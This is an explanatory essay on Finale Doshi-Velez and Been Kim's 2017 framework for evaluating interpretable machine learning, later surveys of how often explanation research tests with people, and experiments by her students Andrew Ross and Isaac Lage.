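# Finale Doshi-Velez's influence on explainable AI, and the work of her students

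## Who is Finale Doshi-Velez, and what did her 2017 framework ask researchers to do?

Finale Doshi-Velez is a computer scientist at Harvard University who studies how machine learning can support people's decisions, especially in medicine. She is the Herchel Smith Professor of Computer Science, according to *Finale Doshi-Velez*, her directory entry at Harvard's engineering school, SEAS. She leads the Data to Actionable Knowledge Lab, which develops probabilistic models, methods for choosing sequences of actions under uncertainty, and ways for experts to inspect both. Her CV lists a 2012 doctorate from MIT on Bayesian methods (which express uncertainty as probabilities and update them as data arrive) for reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn which actions to take. Near the end of her doctorate, she wanted work that affected real life more directly, she told The Harvard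 Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* in 2024. She talked to 40 laboratories in fields including health, education and energy, and a health postdoc happened to fit her methods. She spent 2012 to 2014 at Harvard Medical School, deriving categories of disease from clinical data, and then joined Harvard's computer science faculty. She also co-founded Harvard's new Center for Human-driven AI Research and Methods, which is the subject of the interview *How to reject mediocrity* (Boles, 2026).

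Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the behaviour and outputs of AI models understandable to people. Doshi-Velez's most general contribution to it is a short paper on which she shares equal credit with Been Kim, then a researcher at Google Brain. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) asked how to tell whether an explanation of a model is good.

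### The problem in 2017

Researchers at the time usually defended claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some built a system, showed that it was useful in an application or a simplified version of one, and concluded that it must be interpretable somehow. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as lists of if-then rules or linear models with few non-zero weights, then published an algorithm for finding better models within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches relied on the standard "you'll know it when you see it", and their examples included several of their own earlier papers.

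They also did not dismiss the standard outright. People are the right judges of an explanation, and a model that looks reasonable to them has passed a first test, which psychologists call face validity. But the standard is hard to use for comparing models. Suppose one model relies on five features of a patient, while another justifies each prediction by pointing to three typical past patients. Both are "sparse", but knowing that doesn't help us decide which one a doctor would understand better.

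Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. The statistician Peng (2017) read Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper in March 2017 and agreed, in *When do we need interpretability?*, that the field had no real definition: "We just know it when we see it." Doshi-Velez and Kim went beyond this criticism by proposing a way to test interpretability.

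Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) demonstrated this in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial that summer at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They showed the audience a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and asked people to follow it and clap or stomp according to the answer. This tree had three questions. A later one had about twenty, and the presenters asked whether anyone could explain its overall logic or guess which feature mattered most. Decision trees are a standard example of an interpretable model, but size alone can make one hard to use. The long rule lists and rule sets on the slides were no easier.

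A later finding gave a stronger reason to distrust face validity. It concerned saliency maps, which are images that highlight the pixels on which a classifier's prediction supposedly depends. In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) describe how Julius Adebayo and colleagues, including Kim, compared maps from trained networks with maps from untrained or random ones. For many methods the two looked much alike, so the maps could hardly be explaining what the network had learned. Researchers had missed this partly because the maps highlighted what they expected to see. Kim and Doshi-Velez also report that in some experiments such maps did help people finish a task better or faster.

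### Interpretability and incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim built on a dictionary entry to define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". The words "to a human" matter most because they tie interpretability to a person's understanding, which experimenters can test. Doshi-Velez and Kim conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive and proposed deriving working definitions from data.

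Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that explanation is needed when a goal cannot be fully stated. If engineers can express a goal as a quantity, they can measure it without understanding the model. In an example from Kim and Doshi-Velez, a car maker can count near misses over a series of test drives. Doshi-Velez and Kim called a gap in the stated goal incompleteness, and they distinguished it from uncertainty. A missile's tracked position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. They can do the same with uncertainty from small data sets and poor sensors. An incomplete problem statement, by contrast, produces an error of unknown size. In the tutorial, where they used the word "underspecification", Kim and Doshi-Velez said that neither more data nor a cleverer algorithm will help.

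Their tutorial borrowed a case from pneumonia care in the 1990s that shows why. A model for predicting patients' risk of death learned that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors considered asthmatic patients high-risk and treated them aggressively. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who needs care would have sent asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had been keeping them alive. The designers had specified "predict death" but left out "given the treatment that patients now get". More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule, whereas a doctor who reads it can spot the problem.

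The 2017 paper lists five situations of this sort. Scientists want knowledge but cannot fully specify in advance what would count as knowledge. Safety engineers cannot list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. A lender may want a "fair" classifier but have a notion of fairness that is too abstract to encode. A clinical system may optimise cholesterol levels without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the drugs. Two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may each be well defined even though the right trade-off between them depends on the case.

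Outside such situations, Doshi-Velez and Kim saw no need for explanation. They named ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. A wrong advertisement has no serious consequences. A failure in collision avoidance does, but engineers have studied the problem and validated the systems in real use for long enough to trust them. The tutorial added that people could use explanations to game the system, which is a reason to withhold them even where they might be useful. Peng thought the exempt category would shrink. He wrote that lack of interpretability is fine "until it's not", because whoever has to repair a failed system needs to know how it works.

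### Three levels of evaluation

The paper centers on three levels of testing, which differ in who takes part and how close the task is to real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Cost | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, usually domain experts | The real task, or a shorter or partial version | High | The explanation helps people with this task |
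| Human-grounded | People, often lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Moderate | People can understand and use this kind of explanation |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Scoring by a formal measure | Low | The method does well on the measure |

The more valid evaluations are also more expensive. An application-grounded test measures whether a system achieves its purpose, such as helping doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to use a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a person would help someone else with the same task. Besides being expensive, these tests produce results that are hard to compare across applications.

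Human-grounded tests evaluate an explanation without a real end goal, and the paper describes three designs. In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the one they find better. This measures face validity, so it presumably has the weakness that the saliency maps exposed. The other two designs make it harder for an explanation to pass just by making a good impression. In forward simulation, people get an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model would produce, even if the model is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, people get the input, the output and the explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different output.

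Functionally-grounded tests replace people with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for explanation quality such as the number of features used. Later readers often forget the paper's condition that proxies are most appropriate when the model class, or the regulariser (a penalty during training that pushes a model towards, say, fewer features), has already been validated with people. Both sample experiments for this level include, in brackets, the assumption that someone has run the human studies. The tutorial slides include a somewhat mocking question about whether a model with five units will save more patients than a model with ten.

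Doshi-Velez and Kim made exceptions to this condition, allowing proxies when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical. The exception for immature methods is broad. Researchers could claim it for almost any new algorithm, and the paper doesn't define when a method becomes mature.

Under the framework, the level of evaluation must match the claim, just as a paper on reliability should report more than accuracy. Someone who claims to help doctors should test with doctors, or at least run a human experiment on a closely related task. Someone who claims only a better way to optimise a model class can use formal measures, without recruiting participants. The framework asked all researchers to state how their problem is incomplete, at which level they evaluated, and which features of the task and the method might matter. Some researchers still do this. For example,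 *XALIGN* (2026), on a visual tool for examining explanations, places its expert study closest to the application-grounded level.

### A shallow tree for pneumonia

Doshi-Velez and Kim mention in passing a decision tree of depth less than 4 that helps doctors identify pneumonia patients under the age of 30. A doctor using such a tree answers at most three yes-or-no questions about a patient and reaches one of at most eight end points. The tree is a convenient example for illustrating all three levels.

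At the functionally-grounded level, a researcher uses depth as the proxy and compares algorithms under the same depth limit. If one algorithm finds more accurate trees within three questions, that supports the claim that it is better at building shallow trees. The proxy also depends on people finding shallow trees easier to follow, which this comparison doesn't test. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) provides evidence on this by using a user survey to examine how the number of leaves, branching and depth affect comprehension. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, people used trees to identify suspected cancer cases, and their comprehension varied with the characteristics of the tree. The researchers then trained a model to predict comprehension and used it to choose trees, which improved people's understanding and accuracy on a second data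 set, about Crohn's disease.

For a human-grounded test, the researcher could show lay participants the tree and an invented patient, ask them to predict the tree's output, and record their errors and how long they take. A counterfactual version would ask which of the patient's symptoms would have to differ to change the output. In 2022, *GANterfactual* used a similar test, asking non-experts to predict the outputs of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. According to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, the study randomly assigned 118 participants to three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change to alter the classifier's output, did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The review cautions that results from non-experts may not carry over to clinics.

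The application-grounded test puts the tree in front of doctors who are diagnosing patients. To measure what the explanation adds, the researcher needs one comparison group that sees only the tree's prediction and another that works unaided. In an experiment described in the same review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a saliency map. The last increase was not statistically significant. Without the prediction-only condition, researchers might have credited the explanation with the whole gain. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* makes the same kind of comparison with 101 radiologists, some of whom received only a diagnosis while others received a list of five possible diagnoses or a written chain of reasoning.

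Work with real users can also reveal that the designers chose the wrong task. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard colleague, told Boles about a system that Doshi-Velez had built to suggest antidepressants for patients whom earlier drugs had not helped. The team spent time on what explanations to provide, but he said the tool did not make doctors more accurate. He gave no figures in the interview. The doctors realised that the tool was drawing their attention away from the patient, and that they helped most by talking through treatment options. Measuring tree depth or quizzing lay people could not have revealed that problem. In *Effective AI Decision Support*, the abstract of a talk, Doshi-Velez (2026) now says the benefit of interpretability depends on two assumptions, that designers can present the relevant parts of a model and that people will use them to make better choices.

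### The matrix and the cognitive chunks

In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a matrix with a row for every real-world task and a column for every explanation method. Each entry would record how well people did at that task with that method, and the result for the pneumonia tree would be one entry. Researchers could then factorise the matrix. This usually means giving each task $i$ and each method $j$ a short list of numbers, $u_i$ and $v_j$, chosen so that their product approximates the recorded performance: $M_{ij} \approx u_i \cdot v_j$. Online shops use the same mathematics to guess what a customer will like from other customers' ratings. Factorising the matrix would predict which methods suit a new task, and the numbers might correspond to the factors that make an explanation work.

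Filling every cell would be expensive, because each one requires an experiment in a real application. Twenty tasks and twenty methods would require 400 experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared repositories of real problems, such as clinical cases or suspected discrimination in lending, with domain experts who had agreed to evaluate methods for pay. In the meantime, they guessed at the factors so that researchers could test the guesses in cheaper human-grounded experiments.

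They proposed that the explanation a task needs depends on whether the user wants to know the model's general pattern or the reason for one decision, which part of the problem is incompletely specified and how badly, how much time the user has, and how expert the user is. The time available can range from moments for a doctor at the bedside to days for a scientist with a large genetic data set.

The central idea on the method side is the cognitive chunk, a basic unit of an explanation that a person handles as one item. The tutorial illustrates it with two strings, "LMCI, AIU, PSNI" and "ICML, UAI, NIPS". The letters are the same, but a machine learning researcher reads the second string as three familiar conferences. A clinician can similarly treat "neurological disorder" as a single chunk where a lay person would face a list of diseases. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesised that the form and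 number of chunks matter, along with their organisation into rules or hierarchies, how they combine, and how well people cope with statements of probability. They left open how many chunks people can handle. For instance, a typical past case holds far more information than a single feature, and they did not know whether people can handle as many cases as features. Isaac Lage, one of Doshi-Velez's students, later studied questions about chunks in experiments with people.

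## Has the framework changed how explanations are tested?

Researchers cite the 2017 framework widely, but surveys of the field show that most papers on explanation still report no test with people. The surveys do not show whether the framework made such tests more common, because none compares researchers who used it with researchers who did not.

### How the framework spread

Within months, Kim and Doshi-Velez presented the paper to a conference audience in the ICML tutorial, whose slides called the content "largely based on our paper". They ended with the taxonomy, advice to researchers and open problems for newcomers. A 2019 course page at Simon Fraser University included the same slides. In 2018, Kim also taught interpretability at a Toronto summer school and at CVPR, a computer vision conference, according to her Google Research profile page, *Been Kim*. She and Doshi-Velez published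 a book chapter on the taxonomy the same year.

The ranking site Academic Influence lists 2,448 citations for the 2017 paper, nearly five times as many as for Doshi-Velez's next most cited work, and 103 for the book chapter. The counts are undated, but the site's list of her papers runs to 2023, so they date from that year or later. The 2017 paper's current total is presumably higher.

Many of these citations probably have little to do with evaluation. Of the recent papers discussed below, one cites Doshi-Velez and Kim for their definition of interpretability and another for the idea that different explanations serve different users, and a paper can use either without running an experiment.

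Doshi-Velez also wrote about explanation for a legal audience, publishing *Accountability of AI Under the Law* with legal scholars in November 2017. The paper reviews societal, moral and legal norms around explanations and considers when people are owed one, whereas the framework is for judging whether an explanation is good. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists the paper under a project on getting information from AI systems that people can understand and act on. In a later article on accountability, Kim and Doshi-Velez treat interpretable models as one of several approaches, alongside openness about data, process and software, and inspection of a model's outputs after the fact.

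### How often researchers test with people

The lowest estimate, 0.7%, comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade. They kept only those whose title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "feedback" or "interview", and read the 253 that remained. Of these, 16 were off topic, 109 had no human evaluation, and 128 (0.7% of the 18,254) had one.

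This is almost certainly an undercount. The filter omits the word "study", so it misses abstracts that mention only "a user study with 40 doctors". It also misses papers that describe their experiments only in the main text. All such papers were counted in the total as having no human evidence.

Suh and colleagues anticipated the objection, replying that even if their search missed nine studies out of ten, the true rate would be only 7%. But they chose the factor of ten for the sake of argument. They could have estimated the error by reading a random sample of the 18,001 papers that failed the filter. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, who examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five tested with users, almost thirty times the 0.7% in their own review. The two samples are too different for one figure to correct the other, but the error could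 clearly be more than tenfold.

Of the 128 papers, they found that 13 did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited college students to judge tools meant for pilots or doctors. Many used the weakest of the human tests in the 2017 paper. They asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, which biased the result in the method's favor.

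A second survey, *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), gives a higher figure. It used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading machine learning conferences. According to the model's answers, 11% of the papers included user studies, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model being explained does. New methods appeared in 77%, and 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve.

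These numbers are rough too. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. A 12% error rate is large compared with a figure of 11%, and 25 checks spread over 20 questions give very little evidence of the model's accuracy on the question about user studies.

The two surveys' results differ so much because their methods differ. Suh and colleagues counted every paper whose title or abstract used a phrase like "explainable AI", which presumably includes many that apply a standard tool to some other problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues kept only papers mainly about explainability, at three selective conferences, and used a language model that did not depend on a fixed phrase in the abstract. Eleven per cent of their 617 papers is about 68, from three conferences in two years. That is more than half of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found across all venues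 in a decade. For machine learning research, 11% is the better guide. It would probably be higher if conferences on human-computer interaction were included, because user studies are more common there.

Neither survey measures change over time. The closest baseline is a small review by Miller and colleagues. According to Suh and colleagues, it found that none of the 23 papers at a 2017 workshop on explainable AI included empirical testing. This does not establish a rise from zero to 11%, because if the true rate had already been 11% in 2017, a sample of 23 papers would still contain no user study about 7% of the time. Workshop papers are also not directly comparable to papers from a selective conference.

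There is also slight evidence that citing a call for human testing does not lead researchers to do it. Of the 253 papers that passed the keyword filter, 11 cited Miller and colleagues, who had called for such testing. Six of the 11 ran a human evaluation, about the same proportion as among the rest. These surveys do not include the same comparison for the Doshi-Velez and Kim paper.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Eighteen chose their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Four ran user studies. Eight either did not check faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. People who found explanations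 useful may have been more likely to respond, and earlier research had found that practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misread.

### Proxies without the human studies

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to validate most proxies with people before relying on them. The field seems to have adopted the framework's labels without this condition.

In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on automated measures of explanation quality. They call the 2017 taxonomy one of the most prevalent in the literature, but they present it as a split between evaluation with people and evaluation without them. This merges the taxonomy's most demanding level, which would include tests with doctors doing their own job, with tests in which lay people do a simplified task.

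Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers optimise automated scores without checking whether those scores predict how useful an explanation is to anyone. They propose treating each score as a hypothesis and testing it against people's performance on a specific task. This is close to the first open problem that Doshi-Velez and Kim listed nine years earlier: "What proxies are best for what real-world applications?"

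This evidence suggests but doesn't show that researchers ignored the condition, because neither survey checked whether human studies supported the proxies that papers relied on. The 2017 paper's exception for immature methods is also part of the problem, since it could apply to the 77% of papers that propose a new method.

Automated tests are cheap and quick, need no ethics approval, and let researchers compare many methods on the same terms. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. Their best argument is that people are poor judges of faithfulness. If a heatmap for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, the classifier may have a flaw and really rely on grass, or the classifier may be fine and the heatmap wrong. Someone looking at the picture cannot tell which. A heatmap that highlights the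 dog can also mislead, since a bad explanation method can make a bad classifier look sensible.

So it makes little sense to demand that people validate a faithfulness test by judging which explanations look right. This partly excuses the 56%, but it does not excuse every automated measure. Dembinsky and colleagues sort their measures by qualities that include parsimony and plausibility. The claim that shorter explanations are better is a claim about people, so the 2017 condition applies to it in full. Dembinsky and colleagues also regard human evaluation as the gold standard for whether explanations help.

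Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method may pass some faithfulness tests and fail others, because the tests measure different things. Sun's 2026 Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as complementary qualities that each need their own evaluation. The thesis combines automated tests of highlighted text, a check on the reliability of existing faithfulness measures, and a study of people using explanations to verify a model's fact-checking. It uses human and automated tests side by side, without requiring either to come first, which seems a sensible amendment to the 2017 scheme.

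### Did the call for rigour accumulate into anything?

Moshkovitz and colleagues count the 2017 paper among earlier position papers that mainly listed what researchers should want. In their view, researchers already knew that evaluation was poor, and such papers did not lead to results that build on one another.

Later papers give some evidence that the 2017 call had limited effect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credits Doshi-Velez and Kim, along with Lipton, with trying to clarify the field's definitions and aims, then turns to research practice because flawed methods had kept appearing. In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) described methods that optimise narrow technical objectives while their developers claim broad and vague uses. The 2026 paper makes much the same complaint.

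Doshi-Velez and Kim arguably offered more than a list of aims. Their matrix of tasks and methods was a plan for cumulative research, but it required substantial resources, and the 2017 paper gave researchers no incentive to commit them. Moshkovitz and colleagues recognize this problem and ask reviewers to count evaluation design as a contribution in itself. In their checklist, they ask for precise definitions, falsifiable claims, faithfulness tests, a concrete application and tests with users in context. Most of that would have been familiar in 2017, so it is hard to see why a checklist alone would do more than the earlier paper did.

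They also consider the more relaxed view that foundations may follow from trial and error, as they did in deep learning. They answer that deep learning researchers could always see whether accuracy had improved, whereas explanation research has no such measure. This is a strong argument for the 2017 matrix, whose entries would have supplied one.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

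A more fundamental criticism is that understanding is the wrong thing to measure. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) argues that the value of an explanation is how much it improves a decision. It lists people's ability to predict a model's output, which forward simulation tests, among the abstract properties that researchers measure instead of usefulness.

Their method begins before anyone builds an explanation. Take a doctor deciding on a biopsy. Let $s$ be the truth about the disease, $a$ the doctor's action and $u(a,s)$ the payoff. Without information about the individual patient, a perfectly rational agent picks the action with the best average payoff:

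$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

If the agent sees the patient's features $x$, it can choose separately for each patient:

$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\right]$$

The difference $R_X - R_\varnothing$ is the most a decision-maker could gain by using the features instead of ignoring them. Guo and colleagues scored a biopsy that finds disease as 1, an unnecessary biopsy as 0 and no biopsy as 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, they estimated the difference at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. A difference close to zero would have left little reason to expect an explanation to help.

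They then prove that a perfectly rational agent who has the features and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from those two things and adds no information. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the information they already have. The next step is to record people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how much useful information they failed to use. After that, an experiment randomly gives some people the explanation.

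Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews as examples raised it by 8. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, with a confidence interval of 3 to 10. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Explanations could add almost nothing to people's unaided judgments, so a pilot without explanations could have predicted the result.

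The random heatmaps contained no information about the model's reasoning, yet they helped people make decisions about as much as the real ones did. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. Whatever the reason, better decisions alone don't show that an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning.

Doshi-Velez and Kim could accept much of this criticism, since their application-grounded level already measures performance on the real task. Guo and colleagues add an upper limit on performance, which shows how much improvement was possible. The main disagreement is over incompleteness. The decision-theoretic method needs a true answer and a payoff, but Doshi-Velez and Kim thought people need explanations precisely when they cannot fully specify their goal. Guo and colleagues partly address this by analysing the worst case over a class of payoffs when the payoff is unknown.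 This helps when a doctor is unsure how to weigh a missed tumour against a needless biopsy, but not when there is a danger that nobody thought to include.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Guo and colleagues support their case with a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pooled 106 experiments that yielded 370 measured effects, though Guo and colleagues describe it as covering 370 studies. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Results did not differ significantly between experiments with and without explanations, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations.

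That conclusion rests on comparisons between experiments that differed in many other ways. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether participants in the same experiments were told the correct answer after each case. Usually they were not. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the person and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 standard deviations better, though this estimate rests on only 24 effects and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so the pattern is a correlation. A plausible reason for it is that, without feedback, people struggle to learn when to trust an explanation.

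The results may also differ for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. In these papers, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and warn that other features of the experiments may account for the association. On average, people and AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 result is therefore a poor basis for saying that explanations do not help, but there is no general finding yet that they do.

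### Doshi-Velez's later revisions

Doshi-Velez has herself moved towards asking which qualities of an explanation matter for which use. In 2022 she published *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* with Vera Liao and others, on what they call contextualised evaluation. Her group's *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, from the same year, offers a "harmonized view" of the properties of explanations. A 2024 paper, listed among her publications on the bibliography site CSAuthors, proposes a "Sim2Real" approach to identifying the properties relevant to a task. The term comes from robotics, where engineers train a machine in simulation before using it in the real world.

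This work develops the 2017 programme, in which Doshi-Velez and Kim left open the question of which proxies suit which application. A method for finding which properties matter for a task would address that question. In the talk abstract *Effective AI Decision Support*, Doshi-Velez puts the question in practical terms by asking which parts of an information-heavy strategy people need to see to decide well. Her two examples are doctors in intensive care and negotiators in humanitarian crises.

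### Research on model internals

Much recent work on explanation is not meant for such a user. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. This field accounted for 19% of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, and they exempt research on model internals from their criticism if its main goal is to understand deep learning.

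The 2017 framework includes the motive for this research but does not fit its methods well. Doshi-Velez and Kim list scientific understanding first among the reasons for explanation. However, their levels of evaluation sort tests by the people and tasks involved, while a claim that a certain part of a network detects negation is about the network itself. Researchers can test that claim by altering the part and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted, and asking people whether the claim is clear would add little.

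Testing with people becomes relevant again when researchers claim their findings are useful, for instance for catching dangerous models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* argues that interpretability, if people could trust it, would help find the causes of unwanted behaviour and expose faulty mechanisms behind a model's outputs. Guo and colleagues tried a task of this type. They trained two models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them, and tested whether an auditor, another language model standing in for a person, could tell which was which from a few internal features. Three features held nearly all the useful information, yet even five raised the auditor's accuracy by only 4 percentage points. Under the 2017 scheme this was still a test without people, and a claim that the features help human auditors would have to be tested with them.

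## What did Andrew Ross and Isaac Lage find out about explanations?

Andrew Ross and Isaac Lage were doctoral students in Doshi-Velez's group at Harvard. Ross showed that researchers can use explanations to correct a model as well as to inspect it. Lage led the group's most direct test of the 2017 guesses about what makes an explanation easy to follow, and found that new concepts slowed people down more than extra rules did. Both also worked on ways to measure interpretability with people. In 2021, Doshi-Velez and different co-authors reported an experiment with clinicians that suggests such results may not apply to experts.

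### Training a model to ignore the wrong features

A classifier can be accurate on its training data while relying on a pattern that will not hold elsewhere, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. Existing tools could expose such a pattern but not remove it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made the explanation part of the training. Their explanation is the input gradient, which is how much a model's output changes when one input feature changes slightly. Someone marks the features that should not matter, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them. Training minimises a loss with three terms:

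$$L = E + \lambda_1 R + \lambda_2 W$$

The first term is the prediction error, $E = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk}$, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{nk}$ is the model's predicted probability for that class.

The second term, $R = \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^2$, penalises wrong reasons. The gradient $g_{nd}$ is the rate at which $\sum_k \log p_{nk}$ changes as feature $d$ of example $n$ changes. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if someone marked that feature as irrelevant in that example and 0 otherwise, so only marked features add to the penalty.

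The third term, $W$, is the sum of the model's squared weights. It keeps the weights small, a standard precaution against fitting noise.

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties. Researchers usually choose such constants by checking accuracy on held-out data, but that data may contain the same misleading pattern. Ross and his co-authors instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size.

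One of their experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small neural network trained on the ordinary images classified 96% of the test images correctly. The researchers then added a small grey square to a corner of every image. In the training images the shade depended on the digit, so a model could identify the digit from the square alone, but in the test images the shade was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, while test accuracy fell to 55%. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained the network with the penalty, test accuracy returned to about its original level.

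If nobody has marked any features, the method can generate its own marks. It first trains a model without the penalty. It then marks the features with the largest gradients (usually at least two-thirds as large as the biggest) as irrelevant and trains a second model, which has to find another way to classify the examples. It repeats this, adding marks each round, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert can then choose the model with the most sensible reasons. On the doctored digits, the second model already reached ordinary test accuracy without anyone marking the squares. By the last round, some models had started using the squares again, so the expert's choice matters.

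These were functionally-grounded tests, in which the researchers had planted the false clues themselves and knew what to mark. They concede that marks are hard to specify when single features, such as pixels, mean little to a person. The method would also fall short in the pneumonia case, because marking asthma as irrelevant would make the model ignore a condition that raises a patient's risk. A doctor would need to specify the direction of the effect, which Ross and colleagues left for future work.

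In a follow-up paper, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that penalising input gradients also helped networks resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) made to target other networks.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed that the number and form of cognitive chunks affect how well people can use an explanation. Lage and colleagues tested this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), using decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. Lage, Emily Chen, Jeffrey He and Menaka Narayanan were equal first authors, and their co-authors were Kim, Samuel Gershman and Doshi-Velez.

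The rules described the food preferences of aliens in one version and the medicines that suited them in another. A rule might state that a grumpy alien wants dairy or vegetables on a rainy day. Because nobody knows anything about aliens, participants had to rely on the rules. The researchers varied three kinds of complexity:

- **Size:** a set had 2, 5 or 10 rules, and each rule's output had 2 or 5 terms.
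- **Cognitive chunks:** a set contained 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions that could recur. The explicit version gave each combination a name and used the name in the rules, while the implicit version wrote the combination out in full.
- **Repetition:** the conditions that applied to the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the set.

With each set, participants predicted what the rules would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would change the result of that check. The first task is the forward simulation from the 2017 paper, and the third is close to that paper's counterfactual test.

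The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed responses from 367, after excluding everyone who failed the practice questions and six people who took more than five minutes on one question. The table gives the estimated change in response time, counting only correct answers.

| Change to the decision set | Medicine version | Food version |
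|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in the outputs | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more cognitive chunk | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Chunks written out instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

Both chunk effects were statistically significant in both versions, and repetition was not significant in either. The evidence for an effect of size is weaker. Lage and colleagues write that rules and output terms had a significant effect only in the food version, but the p-values in their table suggest it was the medicine version. Difficulty ratings followed a similar pattern. Each chunk added about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and each rule added 0.05. These ratings may partly reflect pay, since people who finished sooner earned more per hour. None of the three kinds of complexity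 had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed.

The results support the guess that chunks matter. The researchers had expected that naming combinations would help, but people were faster when the combinations were written out in full, possibly because readers had to look in two places instead of one when names were used.

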